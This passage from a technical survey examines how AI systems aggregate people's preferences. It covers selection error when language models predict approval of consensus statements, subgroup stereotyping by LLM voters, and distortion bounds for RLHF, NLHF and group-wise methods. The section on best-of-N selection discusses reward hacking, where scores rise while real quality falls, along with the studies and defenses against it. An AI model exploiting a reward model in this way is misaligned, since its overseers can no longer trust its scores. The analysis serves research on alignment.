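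$$\frac{u}{u-2\beta}\qquad\text{if } u>2\beta.$$

For β = 0.1, this bound is 1.29 when u = 0.9 and 1.5 when u = 0.6. When u = 0.2 there is no bound, because the selected text may be worth nothing to anybody. The full loss of 2β can occur, since texts worth 0.6 and 0.4 can both have a prediction of 0.5, and the procedure may then pick the worse one. (This is simple arithmetic, not a published theorem.) The guarantee for representative slates loses 2β for the same reason.

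The bound doesn't require utilities to sum to one. Individual predictions don't all have to be accurate either, since an overestimate for one person can cancel an underestimate for another. An error that is the same for every text, such as overrating them all by 0.1, is also harmless because it doesn't change their order. But the bound covers only selection loss, and β, the largest error in the whole pool, is likely to be larger in a larger pool.

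### Why a wider search selects for errors

Now suppose that the model's error for each person and text is random and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.3. The errors are independent across people and unrelated to how good the text is. Averaging over n = 100 people reduces the standard deviation to σ/√n = 0.03, so the predicted average is quite accurate for most texts. But the procedure doesn't pick a typical text. A text is more likely to have the highest prediction if its error is positive, and the expected value of the largest error among m texts is at most

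$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

For m = 10,000 this is about 0.13.

This number limits how much the model overrates the selected text, but overrating doesn't always cause a loss. If all 10,000 texts are equally good, the choice doesn't matter. In the worst case the expected loss is also 0.13, which gives a ratio of about 1.27 for u = 0.6. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general version for picking the best of K candidates. It doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent across candidates, as long as large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The loss in their theorem can be twice the amount by which the model overrates the selected candidate, because the model may also tend to underrate the best one.

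A model can also misjudge a text in the same way for everyone. While building PROSE, their system for writing slates, Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements too favourably. Asking about more people doesn't average out such an error. If the shared error varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 10,000 texts can be overrated by about 0.05 × √(2 ln 10,000) ≈ 0.21, whether the group has 100 members or a million. When both kinds of error are present, their variances add, so the combined overrating is about 0.25, less than the 0.34 obtained by summing the two separate overratings.

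| Texts compared | Individual errors only (σ = 0.3, n = 100) | Shared errors only (0.05) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

In an illustrative calculation, increasing the number of people from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the individual errors to a tenth and leaves the shared errors unchanged.

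A wider search reduces coverage loss, because the best of 10,000 drafts is usually better than the best of 16. But it also tends to include more drafts whose predicted approval is too high, so the selected draft tends to fall further short of the best one in the pool.

Whether the group ends up better off depends on the errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) includes a formula for how much of the apparent gain from picking the best-scoring candidate is real. This fraction is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences in quality. Suppose the drafts' true average utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model makes both kinds of error from the table. About 42% of the apparent gain is then real. With 16 drafts, the selected text is on average 0.06 better than a typical draft, while the best one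 is 0.09 better. With 10,000 drafts, these figures rise to 0.13 and 0.19. A wider search still helps in this case, although the gap between the selected text and the best one roughly doubles.

A wider search doesn't help if the model greatly overestimates a few drafts. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a true value of 0.3 but a predicted value of 0.9, and the model predicts all other drafts correctly, at up to 0.8. The chance of getting at least one overestimated draft is 1.6% among 16 drafts, but among 10,000 it is almost certain that one will appear and that the procedure will pick it.

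Selection on errors also affects drafts that arrive one at a time. Suppose a new draft is worse than the current one by 0.03, and the predicted difference has a standard error of 0.03. The new draft is predicted to be better 16% of the time, and in those cases the prediction overstates its advantage by an average of 0.046, or 1.53 standard errors (*The Winner's Curse* gives this factor). If ten such drafts arrive and the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one is predicted to be better than the original.

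### Best-of-N selection in practice

Chatbot developers use the same procedure, called *best-of-N*. They sample N responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model and keep the highest-scoring one. The best-known problem is *reward hacking*, in which the score keeps rising but the quality doesn't.

The distortion is easiest to observe on tasks with checkable answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the accuracy of standard best-of-N rises and then falls as N grows. This looks more like the example with a few misleading texts than the one with normal errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) finds that the problem persists when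 the aim is to win pairwise comparisons, and proposes a variant that provably avoids it.

An experiment by Afrin and Shihab shows that coverage can far exceed the rate at which judges select a correct answer. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems from GSM8K, and five judge models' average scores determined which answer was selected for each problem. Only about 3% of the model's individual answers were correct. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the judges picked a correct one for only 10%, a selection loss of about 3.7. The search still raised accuracy from about 3% to 10%, but most of the possible gain was lost in selection. The models were weak and the task was narrow, so the exact numbers may not carry over to statements.

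Stronger judges can have the same problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But choosing the highest-scoring response gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help with choosing a response, and the correlation within a prompt was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied.

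### How well models predict ratings of statements

The most direct test for statements is in *Generative Social Choice*. The 100 US residents in its abortion survey also rated how well each of five statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). Fish and colleagues then had GPT-4o predict each of these 500 ratings from the person's written answers and their ratings of the other four statements, including the reasons they gave. The average absolute error was 0.93 points. When two ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

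A high score of this kind could mislead in the way Landesberg describes, for example if the model only predicted which people give high ratings. Fish and colleagues checked for this by comparing pairs of statements rated by the same person, which is the comparison that matters for choosing a text. The model ordered the two correctly 87.4% of the time.

An average error of 0.93 is about 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 0.19. With 100 people, 10,000 texts and independent errors, the overstatement would be at most about 0.08. However, the average error doesn't measure how much of the error is shared. A shared error of 0.05 would be only 0.3 points on the rating scale, so it could easily be part of the 0.93, but it would matter more than the rest of the error. Researchers could measure the shared error by comparing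 the predicted and actual average for each statement, but five statements are too few to estimate how much it varies. The five also took distinct positions, whereas the leading drafts in a large pool may be much more alike and harder to rank.

The average error also says nothing about β, which is a maximum.

Boehmer and colleagues tested two ways of scoring statements with GPT-4o. PROSE uses one to choose statements, and the other, which is more expensive and reasons step by step, evaluates the finished slates. They needed a separate scorer for evaluation because PROSE picks statements that its own scorer rates highly, so that scorer would have rated the slates too favourably. The test used 51 people who had voted on comments about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with five comments that each person had voted for and five that they had voted against. Each scorer gave the supported comments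 a higher average score than the opposed ones for 84% of the people.

Boehmer and colleagues also calculated, for each person, the gap between the average scores of the supported and the opposed comments. The correlation between the two scorers' gaps was only 0.13, which they take as a sign that the scorers are relatively independent. This seems too optimistic, because a low correlation can also mean that the gaps are mostly noise. The scorers also seem to share some errors, although the sample is small. Each got eight people wrong, so independent mistakes would overlap for about one person, but both scorers were wrong about four.

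### Errors that fall on particular groups

A model can also make the same error across one part of the population. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models predict how real voters in the American National Election Studies voted in the US presidential elections of 2012 (3,793 voters), 2016 (1,978) and 2020 (5,141). The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, and had to choose one of the two main candidates.

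In 2020, both models were right for about 85% of people, and their estimates of the overall Democratic vote share were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. The errors were much larger for some groups. Both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native Americans by almost 14 points, though the sample included only 89 of them. Their estimates for Black voters were within a point.

The most consistent errors concerned gender and education. Claude put men's Democratic share 8.5 to 10.6 points too low in all three elections and women's 3.3 to 8.6 points too high, so the predicted gender gap was about three times the real one. It also put the Democratic share 4.7 to 10.8 points too low for people with at most a high school education. Llama's errors for men and for this education group went in the same direction. The cause seems to be stereotyping, since Claude gave the same answer all 20 times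 when it was told only a person's gender.

How much these errors affect welfare depends on who is in the group. In 2020, Claude's error was −10.6 points for men and +3.5 for women. These average about −3.6 in a group with equal numbers of each. If the same errors applied in a group that is 80% male, the average would be −7.8, well over the 0.05 (5 points) assumed in the table in size. Errors that cancel in the total can still do harm when the group chooses a slate, or when a veto depends on the size of a minority, because the result then depends on what each subgroup wants.

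Qi and colleagues also tested several possible fixes. Asking each model five times and taking the majority did not measurably change the largest error for a racial group. Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of people, so there was almost no random variation to remove. An instruction not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community raised Claude's largest racial error from 5.1 to 14.0 points in 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 in 2020. Putting the instruction in a separate part of the prompt helped Llama in 2012 and 2016, but mainly by shifting all groups towards the Democrats. Changing Llama's internal activations also moved nearly every altered vote towards the Democrats, and the overall error in 2020 rose from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

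Voting for a presidential candidate is quite different from approving a paragraph, and six facts about a person reveal less than the long written answers Fish and colleagues used. Those longer answers may well reduce stereotyping. But Fish and colleagues report accuracy for their whole sample, and Qi and colleagues show that overall accuracy can be good even when errors for some groups are large.

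### Asking real voters about the finalists

The most obvious remedy is to have the model narrow the pool and then ask people to rate the remaining texts. If everyone in the group rates ten finalists truthfully, the choice among those ten has no prediction error. If 100 randomly chosen people from a large population rate them, and people's utilities for a text have a standard deviation of 0.3, chance can inflate the winner's rating by about 0.06. The inflation is 0.25 when a model with both kinds of error chooses among 10,000 texts.

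However, the best text may not reach the final. If predictions are off by at most β, the best text's predicted approval is at most 2β below the highest prediction, so a shortlist of every text in that range must include it. For β = 0.1, the range is 0.2 wide and may contain thousands of texts. A shorter list can exclude the best text because the model underrated it, and the voters will not know that a better text was left out.

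Real answers are still hard to replace. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores from models alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every judge gives a text 0.7, the text may be worth 0.7, or it may be worth 0.5 and every judge may overrate it by 0.2. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

The Habermas Machine already has a final round of this kind, in which group members rank the last four statements themselves. No experiment seems to have measured how much welfare this step recovers.

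Comparing the finalists in pairs may help a model choose among them. On 7,000 pairs of responses, Landesberg found that direct comparison raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, mostly because it produced far fewer ties. The data included 500 easy pairs that inflate both figures, and the gains were less consistent with four responses to choose from.

### Using several scorers

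Using a separate scorer makes evaluation fairer. When Boehmer and colleagues evaluated finished slates with the step-by-step scorer, those from PROSE had a higher average utility than those from the other methods they tested, though not every difference was statistically significant. But both scorers use GPT-4o, so a text that exploits a weakness of that model could score well on both.

Averaging scores from several models should work better, but only to the extent that their errors differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. One hundred people had labelled each item. On the main dataset, the correlation between the judges' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent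 judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

If the same correlation applied to predicted approval, using nine models would reduce a shared error of 0.05 to about 0.034. The corresponding overstatement for 10,000 texts would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15, and it would still be about 0.13 with an unlimited number of models.

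In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, averaging five judges raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge and clearly reduced the overstatement. More complicated ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when judges disagree, were no better than the plain average at finding correct answers. This is a reason to be cautious about pessimistic selection, which marks down uncertain candidates and which *From Curiosity to Caution* recommends as a defense against reward hacking.

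### Calibrating by group

To calibrate a model, researchers compare its predictions with some real answers and correct for the difference. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that, with calibration, keeping many noisy judges works better than selecting a few. Calibrating all 38 judges gave better predictions than keeping one from each of nine model families. The study is about judges in general and doesn't correct separately for groups of voters.

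Qi and colleagues didn't fit a correction for each group either, but they tested which information to give the model. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama. Leaving out education reduced Claude's largest error for an education group by 64% and had no significant effect on Llama's. But leaving out race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40% for both models, and Claude's estimate for Black voters went from nearly right to 18.5 points too low. None of these changes significantly reduced overall accuracy. Developers would have to test each attribute, because giving a model less information about people doesn't always reduce its errors.

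To improve the choice of a single text, a fitted correction would have to depend on the kind of text as well as the group. If the model underpredicts men's approval of every text by 0.1, adding 0.1 to each prediction for men raises every text's total by the same amount and doesn't change which text has the highest welfare. The same correction could change a slate, because choosing a slate also involves comparing people with each other.

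Correcting errors in predicted approval takes a lot of data. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, measuring a group's average error on one text to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, requires ratings from about 140 of its members. The 2020 survey had only 89 Native American voters among 5,141 people. A correction may also become outdated. The errors for gender and education went in the same direction in every election, but those for racial groups did not. In 2016, Claude had no significant error for any racial group.

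## Distortion in models trained on human comparisons

Training a chatbot on people's comparisons produces a policy, which gives every possible response a probability. How much welfare the policy loses depends on people's preferences, which responses they compare, and how far training may move the policy.

### How comparisons become a policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model so that differences in reward predict which of two responses people choose. The usual formula for the predictions is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Gölz and colleagues apply to each person separately. Someone with utilities u(x) and u(y) for two responses prefers x with probability

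$$\sigma\big(\lambda\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and don't have to sum to one. The steepness λ determines how consistently people choose the response with higher utility. With λ = 5, they choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, but a response worth 0.6 over one worth 0.4 in only 73%.

These inconsistencies are useful because a weak preference produces more of them than a strong one. With enough comparisons, the win rates contain some information about how strongly people feel, which deterministic rankings lack. This allows distortion bounds that don't grow with the number of responses. As λ increases, people become more consistent and this information disappears.

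RLHF fits one reward function for everybody, as if all the answers came from a single inconsistent person. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, DPO produces the same policy as RLHF and so has the same distortion.

### What the reference model rules out

The usual measure of how far the new policy π has moved from π_ref, the policy of the original or *reference model*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may not exceed a limit τ:

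$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\le\tau.$$

This also limits what the model can write. If the reference model never produces a text, any policy that does has infinite divergence. If it produces a text once in a million responses and τ = log 2 ≈ 0.69, the new policy can produce that text at most 6.8% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues use the best policy within the same limit as their benchmark. Suppose the rare text has a utility of 0.9 for everyone and all other texts have a utility of 0.3. The best permitted policy then has an average utility of 0.34. A training method that achieves 0.34 has a distortion of 1, even though always writing the rare text would give 2.6 times the average utility. Like the bounds for a fixed pool, this ratio excludes coverage loss.

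Developers usually subtract a divergence penalty from the reward instead of setting a limit on divergence. Gölz and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent. With a penalty, the guarantee compares the trained policy with policies that are no further from the reference model than the trained policy is. A stronger penalty therefore lowers the benchmark.

### The best distortion a method can guarantee

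If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}},$$

which is close to λ/2 once λ is about 5 or more. The proof uses a response a that a small minority loves. For λ = 10, suppose about 4.8% of people value a at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and the other responses at 0.01 each. The minority chooses a almost every time, and the majority chooses against it about 52.5% of the time. The two effects cancel, so every response wins half of its comparisons with every other.

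The average utility of a is 0.048, five times that of any other response. But the data would look the same if a different response had this higher average, so with many responses a method can hardly do better than guess which one is best.

When each person makes several comparisons, the bound still applies to RLHF and to any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. In principle, other methods could use the information about which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that in linear models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, and a developer could then maximize welfare directly.

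*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves the lower bound exactly. It looks for the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a permitted policy and try to produce the response people prefer, rather than giving responses individual scores. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest welfare.

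For λ = 5, the rest of the proof takes one inequality. For any two utilities between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(5(u(x)-u(y))\big)-\tfrac12\ \le\ 1.25\,u(x)-0.493\,u(y).$$

Let x come from the NLHF policy and y from the best permitted policy. The average of the left side is at least zero, so 1.25 times the welfare of the NLHF policy is at least 0.493 times the welfare of the best permitted policy. The distortion is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53. The argument doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, and it works for other limits on the policy as long as any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted.

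However, the method needs an accurate win rate for every pair. With 10,000 responses there are about 50 million pairs, and a million comparisons cover at most 2% of them. A model has to predict the rest, and the bound doesn't account for the model's errors.

### RLHF without a divergence limit

Without a divergence limit, RLHF always produces the response with the highest reward. If every response can have its own reward, that response is the Borda count winner, which has the highest average win rate against opponents drawn as they are in the comparison data. Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion of this rule is at least about λ for large λ and at most of order λ². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* lowers the upper bound to twice the best possible distortion, or about λ. It measures distortion against the single response with the highest welfare, without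 a reference model.

That result assumes full rankings, in which every pair of responses appears equally often. It should also cover uneven sampling, because a frequent response can be represented by many copies and the bound doesn't depend on the number of responses.

The same bound holds for the Copeland rule. This matters because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, many developers keep only the majority's answer for each pair, and fitting rewards to these answers ranks responses as Copeland does. Some rules that did well under the classical assumptions do badly here:

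| Rule, with λ = 10 and 10,000 responses | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| NLHF without a divergence limit | 5 |
| Borda count, Copeland | at most 10 |
| Plurality Veto | at least 15 |
| Plurality | at least about 5,000 |
| Random dictatorship | at least about 10,000 |

Random dictatorship fails when everyone values one response at 0.001 and all the others at 0. People's first choices are almost random, so the good response is selected only about once in 10,000 draws. With enough voters, Borda count and Copeland would select it, because it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons.

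### How the divergence limit can mislead RLHF

The reward of the top response is a reasonable guide to welfare, but the divergence limit may restrict the choice to lower-ranked responses, whose rewards can be badly wrong. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with λ.

In a slightly simplified version of their example with λ = 10, there are three responses, and two people in 10,000 have unusual preferences.

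| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,998 people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The reference model generates a half the time and b the other half. It never generates c, which might come from a stronger model. The comparison data contain c 30,000 times as often as either a or b, so for every comparison between a and b, there are 30,000 between a and c and 30,000 between b and c.

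Response a beats b in 73% of their direct comparisons, but both almost always lose to c. Response a beats c in 0.022% of comparisons, because the majority occasionally makes a mistake and the two unusual people are indifferent between a and c. Response b beats c in 0.025%, because those two people nearly always choose b. The fitted rewards depend almost entirely on the comparisons with c, so b gets a slightly higher reward than a.

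With τ = log 2, the new policy may use any mixture of a and b but can't output c. RLHF always selects b, for an average utility of 0.0002. The best permitted policy always outputs a and has an average utility of 0.1, so the distortion is 500. NLHF would select a because a beats b in direct comparisons.

Adjusting the size of the minority gives the highest distortion that this kind of example can produce:

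| λ | Best possible, achieved by NLHF | RLHF without a divergence limit, upper bound | RLHF in this kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 640 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 15 | 63,000 |

The results so far assume that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. If they aren't, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded even for a fixed λ. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of reward to rank language models and shows new and highly ranked models more often. In the worst case, its top model could be far less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. This is a theoretical possibility, and they don't estimate the size of the effect on the site.

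### What changes when the data match the reference model

In the example, c dominates the comparison data but the reference model never generates it. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for a version of RLHF with *reward clipping*, which caps extreme rewards.

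Let μ(y) be the probability of drawing response y for a comparison, and let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between μ(y) and π_ref(y). In what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime of the divergence penalty, the distortion is of order λB, ignoring logarithmic factors. If μ and π_ref are the same, the distortion is of order λ, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

The more favourable result allows people to disagree and still assumes the Bradley–Terry model. It depends on reward clipping and a limit on the mismatch, whereas Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch. Oko and colleagues use Gölz and colleagues' definition of distortion, in which the benchmark is the best policy within the divergence limit.

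The example with a, b and c is consistent with this result, because B is infinite if the reference model never writes c. If the reference model sometimes wrote c, training would use much of the permitted divergence to make c more likely, and c is also the best response. By a rough calculation, even a distortion of 250 would require the reference model to write c with a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

A probability that low can be plausible for a text, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose another model writes the responses being compared, and the reference model assigns each of a response's 400 tokens a quarter of the probability that the other model does. The logarithm of the ratio is then 400 × log 4 ≈ 555, and for λ = 10 the bound is on the order of 5,500. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate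 unless the mismatch is extreme. For whole texts, a large B may be quite common, although counting paraphrases as one response would reduce B.

Developers can avoid this mismatch by having people compare the reference model's own responses, as in the standard procedure that Sugiyama and co-authors describe. But as training continues, the model's responses stop resembling the ones that people compared, and the reward model becomes less accurate. This error would arise even if everyone had the same preferences, so it adds to the distortion from disagreement.

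### Near-duplicate responses

Repetition can still distort data from the reference model. Paraphrases affect how often each kind of response appears as an opponent, and the fitted reward depends on that frequency even if nobody's preferences change.

Suppose 60% of people prefer y to x, 90% prefer x to z, and 60% prefer y to z. A response's score is its average win rate against a randomly drawn response, and a draw against itself or a paraphrase counts as 50%. The following table shows what happens when a model adds nine paraphrases of x:

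| | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of each response | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Ten versions of x | 53% | 59% | 16% |

At first x has the highest reward because it beats z clearly. After the paraphrases are added, most opponents are versions of x. Since y beats these 60% of the time, y gets the highest reward. Adding 30,000 paraphrases of c would produce the misleading rewards in the earlier example, even if every text appeared equally often.

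Procaccia and colleagues address this problem in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), as Halpern and colleagues explain. They want near-copies to receive nearly the same reward and to leave the rewards of other responses almost unchanged. Standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't satisfy this condition. Their correction represents responses as points in an embedding space and gives each one a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. (The method also adds a small penalty for large rewards.)

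If x, y and z each cover a third of the space, ten near-copies of x still have a total weight of one third, and the scores return to those in the first row.

The guarantee holds only if responses with similar embeddings have similar win rates. This fails if one added sentence barely changes the embedding but makes the text intolerable to many people. The weights also depend on the shape of the embedding space. A bizarre response far from all the others may cover a large region, and the rewards of the other responses then depend largely on how often they beat it. The correction makes the reward insensitive to copies, but it doesn't guarantee low distortion.

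NLHF has a milder form of the problem. Exact copies don't affect it, but an almost identical response can change its policy, however close the match. For instance, if NLHF always chooses x and everyone very slightly prefers a new paraphrase of x, NLHF will always choose the paraphrase instead, though people would hardly notice this particular change.

Near-duplicates can also make a reward contradict a unanimous preference. This can't happen if each response has its own reward, but in practice one formula has to score all of them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example from earlier work in which each response has two features. One voter values the sum of the features, and the other wants the first feature to be low. Their disagreements about most pairs lead to a reward that depends almost entirely on the first feature.

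If a near-copy of a response has a first feature 0.01 lower and a second feature 0.02 higher, both voters prefer the copy, but it gets a lower reward. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that such reversals can still occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks. For linear rewards, under further assumptions, the reversals disappear if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. The welfare loss from swapping two near-copies is small, but the result is another sign that the choice of comparisons can override the preferences people express.

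### Guarantees for groups of users

All these guarantees concern the average over the whole population, so a group can still fare badly. A chatbot with information about its users can apply different policies to different groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes GLHF, a method that extends the NLHF guarantee to many groups at once.

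The groups may overlap. The method keeps one distribution over responses for each group, and a user receives a weighted mixture of the distributions for all their groups. When a user compares two responses, the method updates the distributions and weights of all those groups. The final policy is the average over all rounds of training.

With enough comparisons, the distortion for every group is at most the best possible value for the whole population, about λ/2. Each group's benchmark is the best single distribution over responses for that group, within the same divergence limit. A policy can beat this benchmark. For example, if half of all users want only a and the other half want only b, any single distribution gives an average utility of 0.5, while serving each half its favourite gives 1, so the distortion for the whole population is 0.5.

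The bound also improves if a group's members agree. Suppose λ = 10 and a group's best distribution gives its members an average utility of 0.8, compared with 0.85 if each of them always got their favourite response. The theorem limits the loss to about four times the difference, or 0.2. The group therefore gets at least 0.6, apart from sampling error, so its distortion is at most 1.33 instead of 5.

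Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced all the ratings while playing 16 personas. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities, used them to derive one comparison per person, and measured welfare on people left out of training. People in the main tests always chose the option they had rated higher, so λ was infinite and the theorem gave no bound.

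| Average distortion for the worst-off group | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, the worst-off group did better with a random choice than with NLHF, which raised average welfare but lowered welfare for several groups. GLHF with groups also did best for λ = 4, with values of 1.09 and 1.06, compared with a theoretical bound of 2.07.

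The coffee result is the more informative of the two because real people supplied the ratings. But Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement, partly after looking at a sample of the data. The divergence limit also stopped any policy from serving one coffee more than about 73% of the time, so a distortion near 1 doesn't mean people nearly always got their favourite.

The theorem's guarantee requires far more data than this study had. With four options, six groups and the more efficient way of choosing pairs, it takes almost a million comparisons in total to guarantee, for a group with 20% of the population, that no permitted distribution beats the policy within the group by more than ten percentage points (wins minus losses). With the roughly 3,000 people in each training run, the theorem guarantees nothing for a group of that size. The method evidently works much better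 on these data than the theorem guarantees.

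## Aggregating preferences while the answer is being produced

Training combines people's preferences before anyone asks the chatbot a question. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and combine preferences each time the model writes an answer. This can happen at every word, in the choice of whose views the model draws on, or in a vote on drafts that the user never sees.

### Reading utilities from a language model

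*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, by Blair and Larson, treats writing a statement as a series of decisions, one for each token. It represents each person by a language model whose prompt contains that person's written opinion. If this model would be likely to write a text, the person presumably likes it. Person i's utility for a text X with tokens a₁ to a_L is the text's probability:

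$$u_i(X)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi_i(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

where π_i is the model that represents person i. Nobody has to rate anything, and because the product grows one token at a time, an algorithm can compare unfinished texts.

Another model takes all the opinions as input and generates a few likely next tokens at each point, so the possible statements form a tree. With two options for each of 50 tokens, the tree contains about 10¹⁵ statements.

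Probability is an odd measure of utility. A model's probabilities for all complete texts add up to at most one, so ten paraphrases of the same idea have to share its probability, as they would share its utility if utilities were normalized to sum to one. Longer texts also score lower. If each extra token has a probability of 0.5, ten more tokens divide the utility by about 1,000. A stock phrase may also be likely under every person's model, whether or not that person agrees with it.

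Blair and Larson tested the measure on 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements. They averaged the log-probabilities over tokens, which removes most of the effect of length. The measure's correlation with people's ratings rose as the model received more of each person's opinion, but Blair and Larson describe it as "still somewhat low" even with the whole opinion.

### A lottery that no group can block

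Blair and Larson's fairness guarantee is for a lottery over statements. Let u_i(p) be person i's expected utility under lottery p. A group S of the n people can block p if there is another lottery p′ such that

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(p')\ge u_i(p)\quad\text{for every } i\in S,$$

with strict inequality for at least one member. In other words, a group with 30% of the people may choose any lottery, but it takes place only 30% of the time and they get nothing otherwise. The *core* consists of the lotteries that no group can block. Unlike the proportional veto core, it depends on how much people value each text.

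Suppose seven of ten people value text X at 0.8 and Y at 0, while the other three value Y at 0.8 and X at 0. Always choosing X gives the highest total utility, but the three can block it because they would prefer a 30% chance of Y. *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's expected utilities, is highest when X has a probability of 70% and Y 30%, and no group can block that lottery.

This works in general. If p maximizes Nash welfare, moving a little probability to some other lottery p′ can't increase the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. It follows that

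$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i(p')}{u_i(p)}\le n.$$

In a blocking group S, every member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be larger. The members' ratios would then add up to more than n, which is impossible.

The proof compares each person's utilities only with that person's other utilities, so it still holds if one person's model gives lower probabilities to every text. This is useful because such probabilities are hard to compare between people. But a lottery in the core can still have low total welfare. If one person values only X, at 1, and nine people value only Y, at 0.01 each, the Nash lottery chooses X just 10% of the time. Always choosing X would give about 5.5 times as much total expected utility.

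The model can draw from the lottery while it writes. After any opening, the probability of each next token is the share of the remaining probability held by texts that continue with that token. If X begins with "Lower" and Y with "Keep", the model writes "Lower" 70% of the time, and the first word determines which group gets its text.

However, the algorithm has to list every statement in the tree to find the lottery. Blair and Larson tested it on an artificial tree with 81 statements, and no group could block the lottery it found. Groups could block a uniform lottery and the statement with the highest total utility, and they gained more by doing so as preferences became more polarized.

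For longer texts, the algorithm can choose among blocks of several tokens, which leaves fewer statements to list. The result is still in the core relative to those statements, but good statements may be missing from the list. If two people both value a missing text at 0.9 and the only remaining one at 0.01, Nash welfare falls from 0.81 to 0.0001. Blair and Larson prove that this loss, a form of coverage loss, has no upper limit.

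### Searching for one statement

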